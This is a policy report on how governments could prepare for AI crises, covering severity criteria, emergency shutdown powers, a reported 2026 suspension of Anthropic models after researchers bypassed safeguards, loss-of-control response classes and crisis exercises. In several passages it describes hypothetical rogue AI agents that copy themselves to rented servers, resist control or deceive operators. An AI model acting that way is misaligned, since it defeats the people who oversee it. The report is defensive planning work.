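The criteria are better at handling many small harms. When users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, no single image would have counted as a severe incident. The criteria group incidents with a common cause and rate them together, as European financial regulators already do for computer failures. A government could do the same if one faulty AI agent disrupted a thousand small firms, each reporting a minor problem.

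Some harms occur constantly, so their presence alone can't signal a crisis. For these, Gomez and colleagues recommend establishing a normal rate and escalating when it changes abruptly, as banks do with fraud losses. This approach would suit AI-assisted attacks on British organisations, which rose sharply in November. But it requires a reliable baseline, and the public record of AI incidents is still too small to provide one for most kinds of harm.

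Ten incidents are too few to establish how often the method would miss a crisis. The people who designed the method also rated the incidents, and they acknowledge that others might have rated some differently. The test is more useful for finding bad rules, such as one that requires proof of harm before a developer has to report stolen weights.

### Powers Britain may lack

A severity level is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis and relied too heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. It recommended powers to obtain information from AI companies, to direct their actions and, if necessary, to restrict access to their models, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Tommy Shaffer Shane,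 who wrote the report, told TIME that officials who needed action within hours might find that the measures they tried had no effect.

The government's one general power is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. These lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them. In principle, they could cover AI companies. But ministers chose other laws even for Covid-19, and a plan should avoid the need to improvise new regulations during a crisis.

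In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers turn off data centres or AI systems if they posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. TechRound reported that eleven MPs backed it. Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take it up, citing the Hugging Face break-in.

The three powers that the think tank wanted differ greatly in risk. A power to demand information would be useful in every class of crisis and would do little damage if a minister misused it, provided that the law protected customers' data. Parliament could pass that power quickly and spend longer on the limits to the shutdown power, which could cause a crisis as well as end one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have a government agency both coordinate emergency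 containment and obtain the access it needs to investigate the cause.

Neither power would have much effect abroad. American companies run most of the leading models, so a British minister could stop a service or close a data centre in Britain without affecting copies of the model elsewhere. Other governments' decisions can also affect Britain, as an American order showed a month after Sobel's proposal.

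### An improvised power in the United States

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cyber defenders. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

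The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as a grave weakness that could help make a cyber weapon work, and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had yielded a number of software flaws and one working demonstration of an attack. It reports that every other model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside experts can check this claim.

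On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

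Within hours of the emergency order, two models were unavailable worldwide. But the order relied on export controls, which sorted people by nationality instead of by the danger they posed. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it cut off foreign cyber defenders working with the United States. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such controls could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

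The legal basis was plausible but uncertain. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, and had done so for advanced chips. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Using software on a company's servers has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considers whether the department could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the government had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

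The order also wasn't based on a published standard, so Anthropic could not know what would satisfy the government. Afterwards the company began drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale in May, they might still have disagreed about the score in June, but they could have settled the dispute in a day or two instead of 18.

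A vague power is also easy to abuse. The government was already in court with Anthropic over a separate attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who gives one party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other. The centre, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the centre's article, pointed out in October that the administration's later framework for AI models was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it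 covered.

A law could keep the speed without most of these problems. For example, it could let an official suspend a model at once but require written reasons within a day and a court hearing within a week, with the order expiring after two weeks unless the court extended it. Anthropic, which lost the most in June, says it supports a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. However, such an order would not be enough to stop a stolen copy. The June order worked because the company complied and controlled the servers.

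### Finding experts at short notice

In November 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, considered how a government could bring in AI experts quickly. The reserve that the June 2026 memorandum calls for is one way to do this.

A reserve has to be larger than the number of specialists on duty at any one time. Keeping eight on duty around the clock, in three shifts, takes 24 people. If a third of those on the list are travelling, ill or already helping their own employer, the government needs 36 names.

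Conflicts of interest are unavoidable. The developer's engineers know the system best but have reasons to play down a fault, while rival companies have reasons to exaggerate it. A sensible reserve would include university researchers and staff from government institutes, who could check the engineers' advice even if they couldn't replace it. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators before major releases, so some officials should at least have met the relevant engineers.

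The plan that sets out the emergency powers should also cover the experts' legal position. In June, the order to cut off foreign nationals applied to Anthropic's own employees. An official drafting a similar order should have a checklist that includes who will repair the model.

### A loss-of-control annex

Two RAND reports from 2025 are a starting point for this annex. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, protected ways for employees to report concerns, and quick, flexible containment measures. In the other report, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and give a first outline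 of the institutions it requires.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what happens after detection. It separates accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from an AI system actively resisting control. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market during a crash, and which operators can reset quickly. For a system that resists control, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

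Gruetzemacher also defines three classes of response. Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre, class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, and class 2 shuts it down widely. An annex could combine these classes with the RAND recommendations. The assignment of decisions in this sketch is only an illustration:

| Step | Who decides | Whom they call | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
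| Check the report | The lead body's duty officer | The developer, the cloud company and AI specialists | What counts as loss of control, and a contact at each company who answers at night |
| Isolate the system at one site (class 0) | The developer, or the duty officer if the developer fails to act | The data centre's operator | Automatic cut-offs and the authority to use them |
| Restrict groups of data centres or parts of a network (class 1) | A minister, with prompt review by a court | Cloud and telecoms companies, hospitals and foreign governments | The legal power, and fallbacks for services that would lose their systems |
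| Shut down power or other critical infrastructure (class 2) | The head of government | Grid operators, the armed forces and allies | How strong the evidence must be, and who decides if the leader is out of reach |
| Reconnect | An official who did not order the shutdown | Independent specialists | Tests for whether the threat is gone, and a restricted mode for restarting |

On the first night, officials may not know whether they face an accident or a system that is resisting them. They could reconnect too soon and have to start again if they wrongly assume an accident, or leave hospitals without their computers for extra days if they wrongly assume resistance. The annex should therefore start with isolating the system quickly at the smallest possible scale, which suits both cases, and should require a check before anyone reverses the isolation.

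Gruetzemacher wants cut-offs to fail in the disconnected position, so that a system that tampers with one only isolates itself. That makes sense for a research data centre, but in a hospital or a power grid, disconnection may itself endanger people. Operators should therefore agree on the default for each site and test the fallback.

Planners should spend the least effort on the most extreme measures. Gruetzemacher reserves class 2 measures for cases where the evidence is extremely strong, because the damage could affect billions of people, but doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly. Officials should settle who could order a class 2 measure, then concentrate on planning for the first hours, when isolating a data centre might still be enough.

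The call to foreign governments is the step most likely to go wrong, since a rented server can be in any country. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance and having diplomatic back-channels. Even a one-page agreement on which office takes the call and what evidence it needs before asking a local company to act could save a day.

### Gaps from 2024

Wasil and colleagues reviewed the American government's preparations in 2024 and found that the National Preparedness Report, its regular review of disaster readiness, did not include AI risks. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at the AI company did not know whom in government to contact. They recommended plans, a hotline and an emergency unit, along with regular interviews with developers' staff, resident inspectors inside the companies, drills, better protection of model weights, and agreed "red lines" that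 would trigger a response.

The government has since made more progress in learning about dangers than in acting on them. Reporting laws, voluntary early access to models and the June 2026 directives partly close the gaps in warning, expertise and division of responsibilities. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant misuse and bypasses of its safeguards.

The largest remaining gap is the response once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, points out that no federal plan covers this. There is also no real equivalent of the inspectors, because companies can withdraw from voluntary testing. The June directives don't put one body in charge of AI crises, a role the proposed emergency unit could have filled.

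### A separate AI plan or part of the cyber plan

Australia's national crisis framework assigns lead ministers to different hazards and has more detailed plans beneath it, including one for cyber incidents. The dispute there is over whether to write a dedicated AI crisis plan or cover AI in the cyber plan. Other countries with a working cyber agency and few AI specialists face the same choice.

The best argument for a dedicated plan is that some AI crises have no intruder. Cyber responders look for a break-in, remove the attacker and restore the system. If a model that a company chose to install begins to deceive its operators, there is no attacker to remove, and restoring the system brings the problem back. A cyber plan would also put the wrong people in charge of an AI-enabled epidemic. A dedicated plan would give one official a clear duty and a budget, and people would notice if an exercise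 left it out, whereas AI pages at the back of a cyber plan could go unread for years.

Supporters of the cyber plan can argue that most AI crises would first appear on computer networks, where a cyber agency already has overnight staff, industry contacts and practice working with those contacts. These were enough to keep payments going during November's attack on Britain's benefits department. With two plans, officials might have spent the first hours deciding which one applied.

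They can also point to the work of maintaining plans. Suppose a plan lists 40 contacts and a fifth of them change jobs each year. If nobody updates it, 36 per cent of the entries will be wrong after two years. Four separate plans that list the same people need 32 corrections a year instead of 8. Governments rarely reward this work, and a plan with the wrong telephone numbers can be worse than none, because officials lose time before they realise they have to improvise.

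On balance, a country in Australia's position should begin with the cyber plan. Supporters of a dedicated AI plan are right that a cyber plan is poorly suited to crises without an intruder, but a loss-of-control annex can cover these if AI specialists own it and can take over the lead. A plan for "AI crises" in general would also combine threats that have little in common except the technology. Health officials would run the response to an epidemic under either plan. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a mixed approach in China, which classifies AI security incidents alongside other disasters but has also issued an emergency guide for generative AI services.

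Washington, DC, organises its plans in a way that would make the choice less important. According to FEMA, each agency writes a short plan for every service it provides in an emergency, covering what the service needs, how much it can deliver and where it falls short. One agency owns each service plan and updates it after real events, and planners combine the service plans into checklists for particular hazards. Cutting off a deployed AI model could be one such service. The cyber plan and the loss-of-control annex would both refer to that service plan, so only one team would have to keep its telephone numbers up to date.

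## Testing the plan and deciding when to revise it

A plan with the right telephone numbers can still fail the first time officials use it. The cheapest way to find its faults beforehand is a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. A facilitator describes events, and the officials explain how they would respond, without moving any staff or equipment.

A discussion exercise is good at exposing unclear roles, missing powers and slow decisions, because these depend on what people know and what they have the authority to do. For example, if a ministry is testing its loss-of-control annex, the facilitator might announce that an AI agent has copied itself to rented servers in three countries. Within half an hour, officials may discover that two agencies both expect to lead, that the law doesn't cover one of the cloud companies, and that the only minister who can sign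 the order is on a flight.

A discussion can't establish whether a capability works at scale. If an official proposes shutting down the copies, the facilitator can only guess how many the team would find. Missing even five out of 100 could undo the shutdown, because five copies that double in number every hour become 100 in less than four and a half hours. To learn what share its team would find, a government would have to put harmless programs on rented servers around the world, keep the locations secret from the team, and time the search.

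Operational exercises come between a discussion and a technical test. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran one called Polaris II, in which 26 countries and more than 600 health emergency experts spent two days responding to a fictional new bacterium. Countries activated their real emergency structures, according to NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic*. An exercise like this can reveal problems that nobody would notice in a discussion, such as a duty officer's expired password.

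### The main AI exercises

RAND has run hundreds of AI simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. They use a format called "The Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND used the format in the 1990s to study attacks on information systems, having already applied it to nuclear proliferation. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They need no preparation and finish in two hours, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups. Notetakers record the questions the players struggle with, the capabilities they want and the plans they lack, and analysts then compare the notes.

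The four Robot Insurgency sessions were about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith and colleagues began holding them in spring 2025 and published the results that October. In one session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. In every session, players wanted a back channel to China, backups for essential infrastructure and a way to attack the rogue agents. They suggested attacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

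Players in two of the sessions also considered what to ask the public to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the response needed. Finding a disagreement like this in an exercise gives a government the chance to settle it before a minister has to make a broadcast.

In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, it causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants. The participants' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, and they also wanted to monitor the spread of the technology and strengthen intelligence work. They debated whether restricting AI models would achieve more than pursuing the people likely to misuse them.

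In the European exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the first turn, criminals misused the government-backed model, which the designers called FlowGPT. The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company. Shamir and colleagues report that without agreed thresholds for a crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also report that specific advice for the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad public warnings.

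The Canadian event was a one-day workshop about possible futures, not a crisis simulation. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Participants considered several versions of 2030, from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human.

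In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide possible responses into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most of their scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one. Monitoring AI incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures are no-regrets measures. The necessary bets include "kill switches" for a superintelligence, and stockpiles and non-digital backups in case people lose control of it.

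For comparison with RAND's exercises, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, and the Munich Security Conference ran one in Munich in February 2025. They gave 14 senior figures a scenario in which an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up and uses AI design tools to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants concluded that existing security arrangements were not equipped for such threats and that governments needed an official international forum to deal with them. Most of their proposals were for preventing an attack, so the exercise is less informative about emergency response.

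### Which needs recur

The table compares the main published findings. A dash means that a need isn't among them, though participants may still have raised it.

| Need | Robot Insurgency | Viral Uplift | Europe | Canada | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better government knowledge of AI threats | Rapid study of AI models | Monitoring the spread of dangerous technology | Independent evaluation of models | Monitoring of AI capabilities | National AI safety institutes |
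| Working links with companies | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International coordination | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans or thresholds agreed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Stronger critical infrastructure | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Plans for informing the public | In two of four runs | – | Yes | – | – |
| Better detection of disease | – | Top priority | – | Yes | AI tools for pandemic preparedness |
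| Shutting down selected machines or AI systems | Yes | – | – | For uncontrolled superintelligence | – |
| Tracing an attack to its source | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Preventing a faction from seizing control with AI | – | – | – | Yes | – |

Better knowledge of AI threats is the only need that appears in all five columns, and it covers several different jobs. These include a team that can study a captured model overnight, an institute that tests models before release, and an intelligence unit that watches who is acquiring biological tools. Mengesha and colleagues would probably count these as separate capabilities, because their capability matrix requires a specific action and target. A need will recur more often if planners word it loosely.

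Still, the pattern favours some breadth within AI preparedness. A government that employs people who understand AI models and know whom to call at the AI companies would be better placed in almost all of these scenarios. Those people would be of little use in a flood, so an all-hazards plan would probably not provide them. Disease surveillance and selective shutdown are narrower needs that depend on the kind of threat, so a government preparing for both biological attacks and loss of control needs both.

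The exercises are much less informative about how much to spend on ordinary emergency services, because players take ambulances and a working treasury for granted and rarely ask for them. Their requests are therefore not evidence that general preparedness matters less than AI expertise.

The number of groups that mention a need is not a reliable measure of its importance. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups mentioned needing communications that the rogue agents could not compromise. If that group was right, many of the measures the other three wanted would fail without them, because nobody could coordinate the response.

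### How much of the agreement comes from the method

Shared authorship and a shared method could explain much of the overlap. Gregory Smith worked on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario about a race between the United States and China to build human-level AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that across six runs of that scenario, players again wanted to check technical claims about AI and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies. The European exercises used the same format, in which notetakers and analysts look for missing capabilities and plans, so even a session that went smoothly would probably produce a list of them.

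The scenarios also steer players towards particular answers. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and players then wanted a way to identify attackers. Officials in the European exercises had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks, and then asked for one. The requests are reasonable, but they partly reflect what the designers left out.

Agreement from outside RAND is stronger evidence, but it is not fully independent. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded the Munich exercise and is one of the RAND centre's donors. Severance and colleagues wrote the Munich recommendations themselves, in response to the discussion. The Canadian participants came from different institutions, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota also drew on published research, including RAND's. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton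 and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure, but it was written for RAND.

Participants' assumptions also affect which preparations they ask for. When the Canadians imagined China as the only country with superintelligence, they identified no benefits, and some called this outcome the worst thing that could happen. Several expected fewer dangers if the United States, an ally, developed superintelligence first. A group from another country might have asked for quite different preparations.

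More runs of the same scenario would do little to solve this problem. RAND plans a better test, in which some groups would play Robot Insurgency with a capability that earlier players lacked, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If their decisions barely changed, the capability would be less valuable than players had thought. It would also be useful to run the same attack with human hackers instead of AI agents. Any need that appeared in both versions would belong in the general cyber plan.

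In October 2025, when the series had reached 52 runs of nine scenarios, Girven, a RAND researcher, wrote that RAND would eventually combine the lessons from different scenarios. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots cover only 20 of the hundreds of runs the centre has now held, so a fuller comparison could change the table considerably.

These exercises test power concentration less than any other class of crisis, although the Canadian participants did consider a military coup and a struggle for control of a company's superintelligence. A government department can't easily rehearse resisting its own leaders, so a legislature or a court would be a better host for exercises on power concentration.

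### Auditing what a government has

An audit compares existing capabilities with what a crisis would demand. Suppose a plan assumes that 500 people will need intensive care, but hospitals can find beds for only 300. Hospitals are then 200 beds short, even if officials sounded confident in the last tabletop exercise.

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment takes roughly this approach, judging 23 capabilities against the worst cases in the government's planning assumptions. This year a new red team, supported by the Government Office for Science, was assigned to challenge the findings. The red team is valuable because officials who judge their own government's readiness have reasons to be generous.

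The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office says only that the government is addressing the "systemic" findings, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities fell short or whether the red team considered AI. Publishing every weakness would help attackers, but the government could publish the number of serious gaps and how many it has closed. The government's planned panels of outside experts, which it piloted in December 2025, may bring some scrutiny.

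An audit of preparedness for AI crises would need its own planning assumptions. For example, officials could assume that 10,000 copies of an agent are running on the servers of 20 cloud companies. Auditors would then check how many of those companies the government could reach within an hour on a Sunday, and how many would do what it asked.

Exercise PEGASUS tested Britain's pandemic response on a much larger scale than any of the AI exercises. Over three core days, it brought together government departments, the devolved governments, local emergency partnerships, businesses, charities and academics. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Early findings shaped the new pandemic strategy, but the full report is not due until this winter.

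Officials could adapt an exercise like PEGASUS to AI at little extra cost. They could keep the outbreak and add an AI company that, on the second day, finds a record of a user seeking help with a similar virus. Players would have to decide whom the company should tell, whether health officials may see the record, and whether it changes the medical response. This would test the AI pages of the pandemic annex without a separate exercise.

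AI companies hold rehearsals too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

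It is unclear how much of this work involves stopping a dangerous model or calling the government at night. A government that plans to rely on companies for both should test them together. Officials could begin with an unannounced call to each company's emergency contact, and later watch its engineers isolate a harmless test system.

### How quickly a plan goes out of date

Governments usually review plans at fixed intervals, which is sensible for hazards that change slowly, but AI changes quickly. The independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

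If that rate continues, the growth between two reviews is a factor of 2^(months between reviews ÷ 3.6). The last column of this table shows the growth if progress slowed to half that rate.

| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | About 100 times | 10 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
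| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |

The length of tasks AI models can complete therefore grows roughly a hundredfold between reviews of a plan on a two-year cycle. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tests. A hundredfold increase would bring that to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and METR's tests mostly cover software. The trend could also slow, but even at half the rate, models would handle tasks ten times as long by the next review. That is probably enough to invalidate a plan that relies on human responders being faster than the agent.

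Officials could review the common core once a year and the AI annexes every six months. Reviewing everything every three months would leave them little time for anything else. Because the AI annexes need more frequent review, narrow plans for AI cost more to maintain than general ones, and a budget should include that extra cost from the start.

### Setting signposts

Between reviews, officials can use signposts to trigger a change of plan. The idea comes partly from water management. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot and colleagues observe that any measure works only until conditions pass a certain point. A dike, for example, protects a town until the river rises too high. Planners estimate that point for each measure and map which measures could follow it, much as a metro map shows where passengers can change lines. They then choose a first step that leaves good options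 open and decide what to monitor so that they can switch in time. Haasnoot and colleagues illustrated the method with a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

An AI pathway could begin with a duty officer who calls cloud companies and asks them to isolate an agent. If agents spread too fast for phone calls to work, companies could isolate them first and report afterwards. If that is also too slow, the government would need automatic cut-offs.

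Officials have to set each signpost early enough to leave time to build the next measure. Suppose automatic cut-offs take a year to install and the existing procedure would fail once agents can complete 200-hour tasks. At METR's rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, so the signpost belongs at 20 hours, which public models have already passed. If officials waited until agents reached 100 hours, they would have less than four months to install the cut-offs.

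These signposts are examples, and a government would have to adjust the figures to its own plan:

| Signpost | Who watches for it | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| In two successive tests, an agent takes over a simulated company network before the on-call team can meet | The cyber agency | Responders may isolate systems before asking a minister |
| A model that anyone can download matches one the government has restricted | The AI safety institute | A review of every annex that relies on a company withdrawing its model, and more money for resilience |
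| Independent tests find that a model substantially helps untrained people work with dangerous pathogens | The health agency and the AI safety institute | Faster spending on disease surveillance, and a pandemic exercise that includes AI companies |
| An agent runs outside its operator's control for 24 hours | AI companies, cloud companies and the cyber agency | A review of the loss-of-control annex within a week, and a containment test within a month |
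| The government proposes to replace officials or soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order with AI systems | A committee of the legislature | A public hearing before the systems enter use |
| Independent tests find little progress in AI abilities for a year | The AI safety institute | Less frequent reviews, and a fresh look at spending on AI-specific capabilities |

The last signpost matters because spending should be able to fall as well as rise. Without it, an agency could treat every alarming result as a reason to spend more and ignore reassuring ones.

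Someone also has to admit that events have reached a signpost. In the European exercises, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A minister in that position might question the test or ask for another one. Officials should therefore publish the less sensitive signposts in advance and let a body outside the responsible department decide whether events have reached them. METR warns that AI abilities are becoming harder to measure, so signposts based on tests also need a backup based on real incidents, in case the tests stop being informative.

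Cass-Beggs and da Mota raise a more basic objection to the conventional approach of carrying out the no-regrets measures and only preparing the necessary bets. They argue that governments may need to start both now, because AI could advance too suddenly to leave time to carry out the bets later, and that the cost is modest compared with the possible harm.

This argument is convincing for cheap measures and for those that take years to build, such as non-digital backups for essential services. It is harder to accept for the whole list, which includes the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people could control it. That ability could be very valuable, but developing it would be expensive and slow. Signposts work best for measures that a government can complete within the warning time it expects to have. If a measure may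 take longer than that, the government has to decide on it before the warning comes.

### Signs that a plan has decayed

Officials can often tell that a plan is out of date without running an exercise. One sign is that its scenarios no longer match current conditions. If a plan assumes that a single company controls the dangerous model, but equally capable models are now free to download, the response may depend on shutting off access when no one can. A plan is also out of date if it gives people a day to respond when recent attacks have taken an hour.

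Contact lists also go out of date. If eight of a plan's 40 contacts have changed jobs, an official who calls ten of them at random has a more than 90% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. The test takes only a few hours, and it is more informative at night, when even a correct number may reach an empty office. Officials should also check that every agency in the plan still exists.

The most serious sign is an exercise finding with no owner, as happened with the 12 actions from Exercise Alice. Each finding needs a named owner, a deadline and enough money to do the work. The next exercise can then begin with the facilitator asking each owner on the previous list to demonstrate the fix. For example, a containment team that promised to reach 20 cloud companies within an hour should have to telephone them.
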